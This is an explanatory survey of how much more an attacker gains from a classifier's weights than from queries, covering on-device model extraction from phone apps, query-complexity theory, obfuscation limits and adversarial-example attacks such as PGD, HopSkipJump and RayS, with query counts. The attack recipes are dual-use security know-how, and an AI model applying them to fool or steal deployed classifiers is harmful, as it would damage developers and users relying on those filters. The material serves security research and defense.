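# How much more an attacker can do with a model's weights than with queries alone

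## What an attacker can see at each level of access

A model is stored as a file containing its architecture, which describes a computation, and its weights, the numbers the developer set by training on examples. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send inputs over the internet. Others copy it onto every customer's phone, where the model answers faster, works without a connection and keeps the customer's data on the device. An attacker who owns one of these phones may be able to get the file. How much more the attacker can learn from the file than from using the model depends a good deal on the attacker's goal.

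Attackers have four main goals, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a technical name for each. Fooling a model ("evasion") means changing an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Copying a model ("model extraction") means getting its weights or building a second model that behaves like it. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Data reconstruction means recovering the training records or likenesses of them.

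### A spam filter with three weights

Take a filter for text messages with two inputs, the number of links and the number of exclamation marks. It computes

s = 1.5 × links + 0.5 × exclamation marks − 1

and turns s into a probability of spam, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. A message with two links and two exclamation marks has s = 3 and p = 95%. The filter blocks anything above 50%.

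The loss measures how wrong the output is. For a message that really is spam, it is −ln p, which is 0.05 when p is 95% and 0.69 when p is 50%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the message to raise it. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each input. Here it is −(1 − p) times that input's weight, or −0.071 per link and −0.024 per exclamation mark. Both are negative, so removing either raises the loss, and removing a link has about three times the effect. Anyone who has the three weights can calculate, without querying the filter, that removing both links and one exclamation mark lowers p to 38%, which lets the message through.

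An attacker without the weights can only send queries, which means submitting inputs and reading the answers. Suppose the filter returns its probability (score output). Removing one link lowers the spam probability from 95% to 82%, while removing one exclamation mark instead lowers it only to 92%. Links therefore matter more, which roughly matches the gradient. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam" (label-only output), the original message and both edited versions come back as "spam," and the attacker can't tell which change helped. This is a minor problem with two inputs, but a much larger one with a color photo of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

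### White, gray and black boxes

An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and the exact weights, and can run and modify the model freely. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be scores or labels. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture, part of the weights, or the public model the developer started from.

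*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that each level of access permits. With queries alone, an attacker can craft attacks by hand, run searches that need no gradient, and use transfer attacks, in which the attacker develops an adversarial example on a stand-in model (a surrogate) and then tries it on the target. Gradient attacks, attacks on the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning (further training) require access to the model's internals. The paper also describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which auditors may run any procedure on the weights but may not copy them.

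Sources define white-box, gray-box and black-box access differently. NIST counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, so someone who extracts a complete model from an app but knows nothing about how the developer trained it is a gray-box attacker under its definition. Casper and colleagues class output probabilities as gray-box information, while most attack research treats them as black-box. *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) calls a model white-box when its inputs and outputs are visible but what it has learned inside is not. For models on phones, the most useful definition is based on architecture and weights, because the file contains both. To interpret a "white-box success rate", though, readers always need to check what the attacker had access to.

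"Black-box" covers just as wide a range. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge," a title that several surveys in the field share), sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers along four lines:

- whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input;
- what comes back, which may be the label, the scores of the top few classes or the scores of all classes;
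- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the training data;
- how much of that data the attacker has.

An attacker who sees a model's scores can do much more than one who sees only its labels. According to one paper, with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks that use the full scores nearly always succeed. When the attacker sees only the top class and its score, the paper's adaptation of a full-score attack succeeded a little over 30% of the time. That rate may be low more because researchers have neglected this setting than because it is difficult. The paper identifies only one earlier attack designed for cases where the attacker sees just the top few classes and their scores, although commercial services commonly return this output.

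The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on resources outside the target model. Suya and colleagues compared two attackers who both see full scores and succeed every time. The one without surrogate models needs 2,317 queries on average. The other first tries adversarial examples made on four surrogate models, queries further only for the images where those fail, and needs 117 on average.

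### Server, sealed phone, open phone

"Weights versus queries" can mean two different comparisons, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. Describing three places where the same model might run helps distinguish them.

| Where the model runs | Can the attacker read the weights? | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's server | No | Metered: the server can count, charge for, log or refuse them |
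| The attacker's phone, sealed | No, secure hardware hides them | Unmetered and offline |
| The attacker's phone, open | Yes | Unmetered and offline |

Somebody deciding whether to ship a model at all should compare the server with the open phone, where an attacker can read the weights and no longer faces a query limit. Somebody deciding whether to pay for secure hardware should compare the sealed phone with the open phone, which differ only in whether the attacker can read the weights. An experiment that compares a white-box attacker with one limited to a few hundred queries may fairly represent the first decision. It overstates the benefit of sealing the phone, because the owner of a sealed phone can still make unlimited queries. Suya and colleagues use this case as their most concrete example of unlimited black-box access, describing a model encrypted inside a secure enclave on the attacker's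 own hardware.

Even when an attacker's queries are unlimited in number, the phone's speed limits how fast it can answer them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's built-in classifiers for text messages took 13.1 to 52.0 milliseconds per prediction on a virtual iPhone. At that speed, 10,000 queries take about two to nine minutes, and a million take about four to fourteen hours.

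Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, doubt that large query attacks are practical on devices, because 10,000 queries noticeably raise power consumption and a defender could detect and stop them. This objection applies to an attack running on somebody else's device, but an attacker who uses their own phone, plugged into a charger with the network off, has no defender to detect the queries.

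A developer can restore some of the limit on queries to an on-device model. Atrey and colleagues suggest either letting the model degrade as queries accumulate or keeping the last step, the table that turns the model's output into an actual offer or service, on a server that each new query has to contact. The second option gives up part of the offline use that made running the model on a phone attractive.

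### Three measures of the same advantage

The advantage of holding the weights can mean a higher success rate at a fixed query budget, fewer resources needed to reach a fixed success rate, or the gap in success rate that remains when queries are unlimited (the ceiling). Here are the success rates of two made-up attacks for an attacker who queries the model and for one who reads its weights.

| | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | Unlimited queries | Readable weights |
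|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 70% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Attack B | 55% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

For attack A, the gap in success rate between attackers with and without the weights is 78 points at a budget of 1,000 queries, but only one point once the attack reaches its highest success rate. To succeed 95% of the time, an attacker limited to queries needs 100,000 of them. These take 33 minutes on a sealed phone at 20 milliseconds each, or cost $100 on a server that charges a dollar per thousand. If an attacker with the weights needs ten seconds of computing, the attack is 200 times faster than on the phone, but this saves only about half an hour.

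For attack B, the gap between having the weights and having only queries is 35 points at 1,000 queries. This is smaller than the gap for attack A, but it hardly closes with more queries, and no number of queries brings the success rate to 90%. The weights contain information useful to attack B that can't be recovered from the model's answers. Sealing the phone would delay attacker A by only half an hour, but it would permanently prevent a third of attacker B's successes.

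Published results usually report only one of these measures. The comparison of 20% with nearly 100% holds the number of queries fixed at 10,000. Atrey and colleagues instead measured time. They trained a small neural network on 30,000 customer sessions from a telecommunications retailer to choose which offer to show each customer, then timed how long an attacker needed to find inputs that produce every possible offer. Working backward through the model's internals took 0.05 seconds. Random queries took 1.5 seconds when the attacker knew which inputs the model uses, and 55 seconds when 1,000 irrelevant inputs were mixed in. The slowest attack took about a thousand times as long as the fastest, but all three reached the same ceiling, finding inputs for every offer in under a minute. Much of the difference in time came from not knowing which inputs the model uses, rather than from not knowing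 its weights.

Attacks can also rank differently depending on how their effort is measured. Suya and colleagues object to comparing transfer attacks at a fixed number of optimization steps, since an attacker cares about time and money. In their tests, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for more steps, and it still finished sooner than another attack stopped at the usual 40 steps.

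### How models reach phones, and how the files come out

On-device models ship as ordinary files. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of AI on phones, lists the common formats: .tflite for LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. The simplest way to steal a model is to download an app, unpack it and search for files with those extensions. If the developer encrypted the file, the app still has to decrypt it before the model can run, so an attacker can run the app on a modified phone and copy the model from memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes the same weakness for language models on phones. Attackers can also use side channels, such as power draw and cache timing, but these mainly reveal the model's architecture.

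*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 1,468 apps that use machine learning and found that 41% did not protect their models. Simple techniques for watching a running app extracted the models from 66% of the protected ones. Many models were still easy to extract four years later, when Nayan and colleagues found 16,500 models in about 210,000 Android apps and could take 48.81% of them in readable form directly from the app package, or 33.83% after removing duplicates.

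However, Huang and colleagues failed to recover a complete, usable copy of any of the ten encrypted models they tried to extract from memory. Some apps resisted instrumentation, some required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account before the model would load. These obstacles mostly stop researchers who are collecting models in bulk, since a thief who wants one bank's model can open an account there. Custom encryption and unusual software frameworks, which Huang and colleagues also point to, are a stronger obstacle because they make it hard to recognize the model in memory at all.

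An attacker may not need to read the weights of a model inside an app to make unmetered queries to it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DeMistify, a tool that finds the code an app uses to run its model and writes scripts to run the model through that code. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%).

Phone makers also ship their own models. Apple delivers its models inside the operating system, in separately packaged test variants, or as downloads on demand. Agyemang and colleagues gathered 1,137 of these model files and found readable parameters in 368. More than half of the 1,137 files came from firmware that Apple distributes publicly, so collecting those didn't require breaking into a phone.

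An attacker who has the model file may still lack full white-box access. App formats usually omit what is needed to compute gradients, so the attacker has to rebuild it. Agyemang and colleagues had the network weights for Apple's US-English message filter but could not find the component that turns text into the network's numerical input. They tested the filter with a substitute they invented and treat the results as approximate.

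Huang and colleagues sort attackers on phones into three kinds. A model-level adversary can access the model file, which they consider often practical. An execution-level adversary watches the model run, which is easy on one's own phone and much harder on a stranger's. An input-level adversary controls what goes into the victim's model. They rate this the least practical because users normally choose their own inputs, as with an app that examines photos of the user's skin. But a spam filter's inputs are written by strangers, so a spammer can test messages on a phone at home and then send the finished one to a victim whose phone runs the same file. When Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 test messages, Apple's Indian-English filter changed its answer on 13 of them, with identical results in the iPhone, iPad and test-device copies.

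## When queries can replace weights in theory

An attacker who could query a classifier on every possible input would know everything it does without seeing its weights. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale that runs from no queries to infinitely many. The number of queries an attacker needs to do as well as with the weights depends on the model, and ranges from a handful to more than any attacker could feasibly make.

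### A linear model gives up its weights in d + 1 queries

The spam filter with three weights is an easy case. If it returns its probability p, an attacker can undo the last step of the calculation and recover s = ln(p / (1 − p)). An empty message gets p = 26.9%, so s = −1, which is the constant term. A message with only one link gets 62.2%, so s = 0.5 and a link adds 1.5. A message with only one exclamation mark gets 37.8%, so s = −0.5 and an exclamation mark adds 0.5. After three queries, the attacker knows all three weights.

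A model of this type, called logistic regression, has d + 1 unknown numbers when it has d inputs, and each query supplies one equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. One model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, another 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. (Attackers can also recover the weights of some neural networks from their answers, but with far more queries.)

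Returning only labels slows this attack but doesn't stop it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) start with two messages that differ in one input, one blocked and one not, and repeatedly halve the interval between them to find where the label changes. Twenty queries per input locate that point to within a millionth of the starting interval. If the spam filter accepted fractional counts, the attacker would find that it starts blocking at 0.67 links with no exclamation marks, or at two exclamation marks with no links. A link therefore weighs three times as much as an exclamation mark. The attacker still doesn't know the overall scale of the weights, but the scale has no effect on which messages the filter blocks. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used scores.

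Halving doesn't work when an input can only be yes or no, such as whether a message contains the word "free." Lowd and Meek proved that for such filters, working out whether a given word ever affects the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. But a spammer can get past the filter without working this out. If every change to the message counts equally, their algorithm finds a version that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. So an attacker can sometimes do nearly as well as someone with the weights without learning them.

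### A password check gives up almost nothing

Lowd and Meek also describe a filter that lets through exactly two messages, one of which the attacker already knows. The other may be the one the attacker wants, but the attacker can find it only by guessing luckily or trying every possible message.

This is the same problem as guessing a password. With 64 yes/no inputs there are 2^64 possibilities, about 18 billion billion. At 20 milliseconds per query, a phone would need nearly 12 billion years to try them all. Someone with the file could read the password immediately if the developer had stored it in plain form.

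Auditors face the same difficulty. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a classifier that returns 1 at a single point in the plane and 0 everywhere else. To check whether a small change to some input could flip the answer, an auditor has to know whether that point is nearby. Anyone with the weights can read the point's two coordinates from them, but no finite number of queries can settle the question, since the point could always be one that the auditor didn't try.

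### Counting the queries in between

For cases between these extremes, Głuch and Urbanke measure damage as the share of inputs an attacker can make the classifier get wrong by moving each input at most ε. Suppose an attacker who knows the classifier fully could reach 40%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach half that share, 20%, with at least 99% probability over the training sets the developer might have drawn.

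The attacker makes all the queries first and then commits to a perturbation rule that changes each input by at most ε. This resembles a transfer attack in which the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers and then stops querying. Attacking a particular photo while continuing to query is a different problem, and the definition doesn't count those queries.

Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the query complexity for models that answer yes or no:

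query complexity ≥ log₂ [ (1 − κ) / supₚ P(p works) ]

- κ is the probability of failure that the attacker accepts, which is 0.01 in the definition above.
- p is a perturbation rule.
- P(p works) is the probability that rule p does at least half the possible damage, when the training set and any random choices made in training are drawn at random.
- supₚ means the highest value that any single rule can reach (strictly, the least upper bound). It is the success rate of the best attack that uses no queries at all.

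The proof is a counting argument. An attacker who asks q yes/no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can produce at most 2^q different rules. If each rule works against at most a share s of the possible classifiers, together they work against a share of at most 2^q × s. This bound must be at least 1 − κ, so q must be at least log₂((1 − κ) / s).

Suppose no rule works against more than one in 2^20 (about a million) possible classifiers. With κ = 0.01, the formula gives 19.99, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries. With 19 queries, the attacker could choose among 524,288 rules, which would cover at most half of the possible classifiers.

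The number of queries needed can be much higher than the bound. Any one guess at a 64-bit password is correct for only one of the 2^64 possible passwords, so the same argument gives a minimum of about 64 queries, but a real search needs up to 2^64. The bound is so low because it allows for each answer eliminating half of the remaining candidates, while a wrong guess eliminates only one.

The bound is lower when the classifier returns a score, because each answer can carry more information. If the score is a probability rounded to three decimal places, each query has about 1,000 possible answers instead of two, and the minimum in the one-in-a-million example drops from 20 queries to three. Prior knowledge also lowers the bound, since an attacker who knows which public model the developer started from has fewer possible classifiers to tell apart. If the best single rule then works against one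 in 32 of them, the minimum is five queries.

### Nearest neighbors, straight lines and ellipsoids

The same training data can produce models with very different query complexities. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Głuch and Urbanke analyze it on an artificial task where the two classes lie along two parallel line segments. The boundary runs roughly halfway between the segments, but where one segment happens to have a gap in its examples, the boundary bulges toward it, and a small shift can push an input across. The gaps occur at random, so finding one says almost nothing about where the others are. The attacker has to explore the whole length, and the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, m. (The proof covers an attacker who wants a certain fixed share of the white-box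 damage, not necessarily half.)

If the developer instead fits a straight line to the same data, the attacker can find two points on the line by repeated halving and work out the whole line from them. The number of queries no longer depends on m. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, has a query complexity of zero on this task once trained on enough data, because the permitted shifts are too small to cross its boundary. Even an attacker with the weights can do no damage. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a model is easy to attack or that there is nothing to gain from attacking it.

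Their other main example is a quadratic neural network, which squares the values in its hidden layer. The network has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in d dimensions, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries, because the ellipsoid could be facing any direction. They proved this only for a simplified model in which the errors fill a single cap-shaped region, and they conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also expect about d² queries to be enough, since it takes roughly that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

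These guarantees matter more on a server with metered queries than on a phone. For d = 500, and ignoring constant factors, an attacker would need between 500 and 250,000 queries to copy the quadratic network. A phone that answers each query in 20 milliseconds would answer 250,000 in 83 minutes. At that speed, copying a nearest-neighbor model with 50,000 training examples would take about 17 minutes if each example required one query.

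Greater accuracy also raises the bound, though slowly. For learning algorithms that meet certain conditions, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs at least log₂(η / 3Cδ) queries, where δ is the model's ordinary error rate, η is the share of inputs on which a white-box attacker can cause an error, and C allows for some inputs being more error-prone than others. With η = 50% and C = 1, the attacker needs at least 18 queries against a model that errs once in a million inputs, and at least 28 against one that errs once in a billion. A larger C lowers the minimum.

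A developer can also add randomness on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defense that works on top of any classifier and guarantees that an attacker needs at least on the order of ε / (√d × ε′) queries, where ε is the distance between the classes and ε′ is how far the attacker may move an input. For a color photo with d = 150,528 inputs, √d is about 388. To guarantee 100 queries, again ignoring constants, the attacker's changes would have to be smaller than 1/38,800 of the distance between the classes. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't see the random choices, so it doesn't hold if the developer ships them in a readable file.

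### What the bounds assume about the attacker

The attacker in these proofs has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct answer for every input, and the learning algorithm. The only unknowns are the training set and any random choices made during training. An attacker who also knew those could rerun the training and get the exact model without any queries.

The assumption of such a capable attacker strengthens the minimums, because a real attacker who knows less can't need fewer queries. But it makes estimates of the sufficient number of queries less useful. Twenty answers might in principle single out the right rule, yet finding that rule could take more computing power than anyone has. Real attackers also have to learn things that the attacker in the proofs already knows, such as what the data looks like.

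It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary data. A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021), notes that the security results based on limiting an attacker's queries or computing power cover only some synthetic distributions. For a commercial image classifier, P(p works) is hard to calculate because it depends on every model the developer might have trained.

### A cheap attack can help the defender

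Ashtiani and colleagues give their attacker a set of inputs and the harder job of finding an adversarial example for every input that has one. They call an attacker perfect if it does this, efficient if its number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and proper if it queries only points within the permitted distance of those inputs. Unlike Głuch and Urbanke's attacker, it knows which inputs it has to attack before it starts querying.

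Whether such an attacker exists can depend on the shape of the permitted changes. Suppose a classifier divides a plane with a straight line, and the attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond centered on it. If the line cuts the diamond, at least one corner gets a different label from the center, so checking the four corners is enough. If the permitted region is a circle, no finite set of points is enough, because a line can cut off a sliver of the circle that contains none of them. A finite set is enough if slightly larger changes also count. With a 1% tolerance, for example, the attacker can check the corners of a 23-sided polygon.

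Ashtiani and colleagues prove that when a perfect, proper and efficient attacker exists, a developer can train a robust classifier with not much more data than an ordinary one needs. The developer runs the attack on the training examples and adds the points it queries to the training set. A classifier that classifies the whole enlarged set correctly has no adversarial examples near the training data, because the attack would have found them. The proof assumes that some classifier in the family is perfectly accurate and robust, and that a small subset of the data is enough to reconstruct a classifier from the family that fits all of it.

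Conversely, if robust training needs a huge amount of data even under these conditions, then no perfect, proper and efficient attacker can exist. Some adversarial examples may exist, but finding all of them takes many queries. This is only partly reassuring for a developer who can limit queries, because an attack that works half the time is good enough for a spammer. Ashtiani and colleagues leave open the case of attackers who are allowed to miss some examples.

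### Can a developer scramble the file so that it reveals no more than queries?

If a model has to be stored on a user's phone, the developer might try to rewrite its file so that reading it is no more useful than running it. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) explains it with a program that contains a credit card number. The obfuscated version should not reveal the number if it appears only in a programmer's comment, which has no effect on what the program does, but no obfuscation can hide the number if the program prints it whenever someone enters 0.

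The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original without being vastly larger or slower. For every efficient attacker who reads the program and answers a yes/no question about it, there must also be an efficient simulator that only makes queries and outputs "yes" with almost the same probability. Linear models meet this standard trivially because queries already reveal the whole function.

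Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first published in 2001, proved that no method can do this for every program. The proof starts with two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long, and two programs:

- C returns β if its input is α, and returns zeros otherwise.
- D takes *another program* as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

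Someone who has both files can feed C's file to D and get 1. If they instead feed D the file of a program Z that always returns zeros, D almost certainly returns 0, so one run is enough to tell C from Z. Scrambling the files doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled programs must still return the same outputs as the originals.

Someone limited to queries can't run this test, because they have no file of C to give to D. To write their own program that passes D's test, they would need to know the secrets. They can't tell C from Z unless they guess α, because every other input returns zeros on both. The chance of guessing α shrinks exponentially with k.

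Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program by adding an input that selects which of them runs. If the program's input size is fixed, the scrambled file may be too long to feed back into itself, and they solve this with cryptographic functions whose outputs look random. Queries to a program in the resulting family reveal essentially nothing about its code, but anyone with *any* working version of the program can reconstruct the original source.

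If tasks such as factoring large numbers are hard, the impossibility holds even for a basic kind of neural network, a circuit with a fixed number of layers in which each unit checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Still, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived." It depends on a program that inspects copies of itself, which models such as spam filters aren't trained to do. The proof rules out a method that protects every model, but it doesn't show that any particular model's weights give an attacker useful information that queries would not.

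The proof also leaves several kinds of protection possible. Cryptographers have built obfuscators for functions that return 1 for exactly one input, such as simple password checks. Someone who has the obfuscated file still has to guess that input, but with no limit on the number of guesses. The proof also doesn't exclude a scrambled program that is correct on only most inputs of a specified kind, which might be good enough for a classifier that already makes mistakes.

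Another possibility is indistinguishability obfuscation, which gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated file came from. This would hide any detail of a model's file that another file of the same size and behavior could lack, but not a fact that every such file reveals. Barak describes a candidate method from 2013 that was far from practical. The only implementation Barak knew of at the time turned a circuit of only 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

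Secure hardware avoids the impossibility proof because the proof relies on the attacker having a working copy of the program to use as an input. The owner of a sealed phone can run the model but can't copy it out, so they have no file to give to D.

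## Fooling a classifier with exact gradients and with estimated ones

Researchers have measured how many queries an attacker needs to fool an image classifier as well as an attacker who has the weights. They mostly use ImageNet, which has photos in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the changed image and the change stays within a fixed limit.

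Two kinds of limit are common. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each color value separately. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ2 limit of 10, an attacker who changes all 150,528 color values of a 224-by-224 photo equally can move each by about 6.6 levels.

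### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with the weights normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the rule for each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip[ xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

- xₜ is the image after t steps, and y is its correct label.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one number for each color value.
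- sign turns each of those numbers into +1, −1 or 0.
- α is the step size.
- Clip pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a color value of 100 with a positive gradient rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108 in four steps, and Clip then holds it at 108. If the gradient later turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. All the other values move at the same time. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

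The attacker gets the whole gradient from one backward pass, which runs from the loss back through the network's layers and takes only a few times as much computation as one prediction. If a prediction takes 20 milliseconds, a ten-step attack takes around a second.

### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

An attacker who sees only scores can measure how the loss changes in any direction. They query the model with the image nudged slightly one way, then the opposite way, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two images. Doing this for each of the image's 150,528 color values takes 301,056 queries, or about 100 minutes at 20 milliseconds each. Ten gradient steps would take about 17 hours on a sealed phone, or cost about $3,000 on a server that charges a dollar per thousand queries.

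A cheaper method nudges all the values at once in a random direction u, and averages the results over n directions:

∇L ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ ] × uᵢ

Here σ is the size of the nudge, and each term takes two queries. Take the spam filter with three weights, and suppose it accepts fractional counts. At two links and two exclamation marks, its exact gradient was −0.071 per link and −0.024 per exclamation mark. Nudging both inputs up and down together gives a slope of −0.095, so the first estimate is (−0.095, −0.095). Both signs are right, but the two values are equal even though links matter more. Nudging links up and exclamation marks down, and then the reverse, gives a slope of −0.047, so the second estimate is (−0.047, +0.047). The average of the two estimates is (−0.071, −0.024), the exact gradient.

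This saves no queries with two inputs, because testing them one at a time also takes four. On a photo, the attacker saves queries by stopping long before the estimate is exact. Fifty pairs of queries test only 50 directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so the estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(50/150,528) = 0.018 with the true gradient (1 is a perfect match). A small step along the estimate raises the loss about 1.8% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient.

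That can still be enough. The 2018 attack NES works this way. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table in which NES needed 1,632 queries on average against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and succeeded 82.7% of the time. Those queries make 816 pairs, which would give a similarity of about 0.07 if the gradient hardly changed along the way. Ordinary classifiers are so fragile that 7% of the best possible effect often changes the answer.

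An attacker also needs only the signs of the gradient's numbers, and not all of them. If the numbers are all equally large and the attacker gets 60% of the signs right, the right ones push the loss up and the wrong ones push it down, which leaves 20% of the full effect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the signs of the largest 20–30% of the gradient's numbers were enough to succeed more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

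Neighboring pixels also often have similar gradients. If an attacker treats each 7-by-7 block as one unit, a photo has 3,072 gradient values to estimate instead of 150,528, and a full two-sided measurement takes only 6,144 queries.

Guessing sign patterns at random is still impractical. By Liu and colleagues' formula, about 15 trillion random patterns are enough for an even chance that one has a similarity of 0.1 with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. The formula overestimates the number, and a normal approximation puts it closer to 50 million, but no practical attack could test that many either, so useful attacks build on the answer to each query.

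### Random search with squares

Square Attack, from 2020, uses the model's scores without estimating a gradient. It picks a square at a random position in the photo and shifts the color values inside it up or down as far as the limit allows. Then it queries the model. If the score for the correct class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another square.

A square of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 color values, so one query tests a guess about 5% of the photo's signs. Most guesses are wrong, but each wrong guess uses only one query. Every change also uses the full allowance from the start, whereas estimating a gradient takes many queries to test tiny changes that aren't part of the final image.

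### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

A small nudge changes the label only near the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first and then move along it toward the original photo. HopSkipJump does this in four steps:

1. Start with an image that the model already puts in a different class, such as another photo.
2. Repeatedly halve the interval between that image and the original until the boundary is found. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024 of the starting distance.
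3. Add n small random changes to the boundary image, one at a time, and query each result. Count a change as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, multiply each change by its count, and average them. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
4. Move a little in that direction, then halve back toward the original. The new boundary image is usually closer to it. Return to step 3.

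With 100 random changes, one round takes about 120 queries, including those for two binary searches. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that, under an ℓ2 limit, HopSkipJump spends 93% of its queries on the random changes.

Earlier attacks used their queries less efficiently. The original Boundary Attack makes random moves and keeps those that bring it closer, and it needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. OPT instead searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. It measures the distance to the boundary, dist, in its current direction and the distance dᵢ after adding each of n random changes rᵢ, then moves by

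δ = (1/n) × Σ (dist − dᵢ) × rᵢ

A random change that shortens the distance gets a positive weight. Measuring each distance takes a binary search, so with 200 directions and ten queries per search, one estimate takes 2,000 queries. Sign-OPT checks only whether each distance got shorter, which takes one query at the old distance, so an estimate takes only 200.

RayS, designed for ℓ∞ limits, goes further by changing every color value by the same amount and choosing only whether each goes up or down. It starts with all values going up and finds the boundary. Then it reverses half of the image and uses one query at the old distance to check whether the model still misclassifies the image. If so, RayS keeps the reversal and measures the new, shorter distance. It continues with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. After six rounds it has tested 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 reversals, and the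 smallest blocks contain 2,352 color values each. Liu and colleagues prove that attacks of this type approach the true gradient's signs as the number of queries grows, so they can eventually match FGSM. The proof doesn't extend to PGD, which is stronger because it recalculates the gradient after each step.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that RayS measures distances more precisely than it needs to. Their attack compares two candidate directions by trying both at the same distance. If only one produces a wrong label, that one is better, so the attack doesn't need the exact distances. The ADBA-md version chooses the distance so that each direction has an even chance of producing a wrong label. Each comparison then separates the candidates half the time, so finding the better one takes two comparisons on average, or four queries. In tests it took 3.4 to 3.9 queries, while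 each of RayS's searches took about ten.

### How many queries attacks have needed

The table below gives results published before 2025 for attacks that succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. The figures from Debenedetti and colleagues are the numbers of queries needed to bring the median change down to the limit.

| Attack | Attacker uses | Model and data | Limit | Queries | Tested by |
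|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 10 | 9,731 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 10 | 4,555 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 10 | 2,873 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 10 | 1,752 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
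| HopSkipJump | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3,591 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| RayS | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 328 (median) | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| RayS | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 721 (median), 1,244 (mean) | Wang and colleagues |
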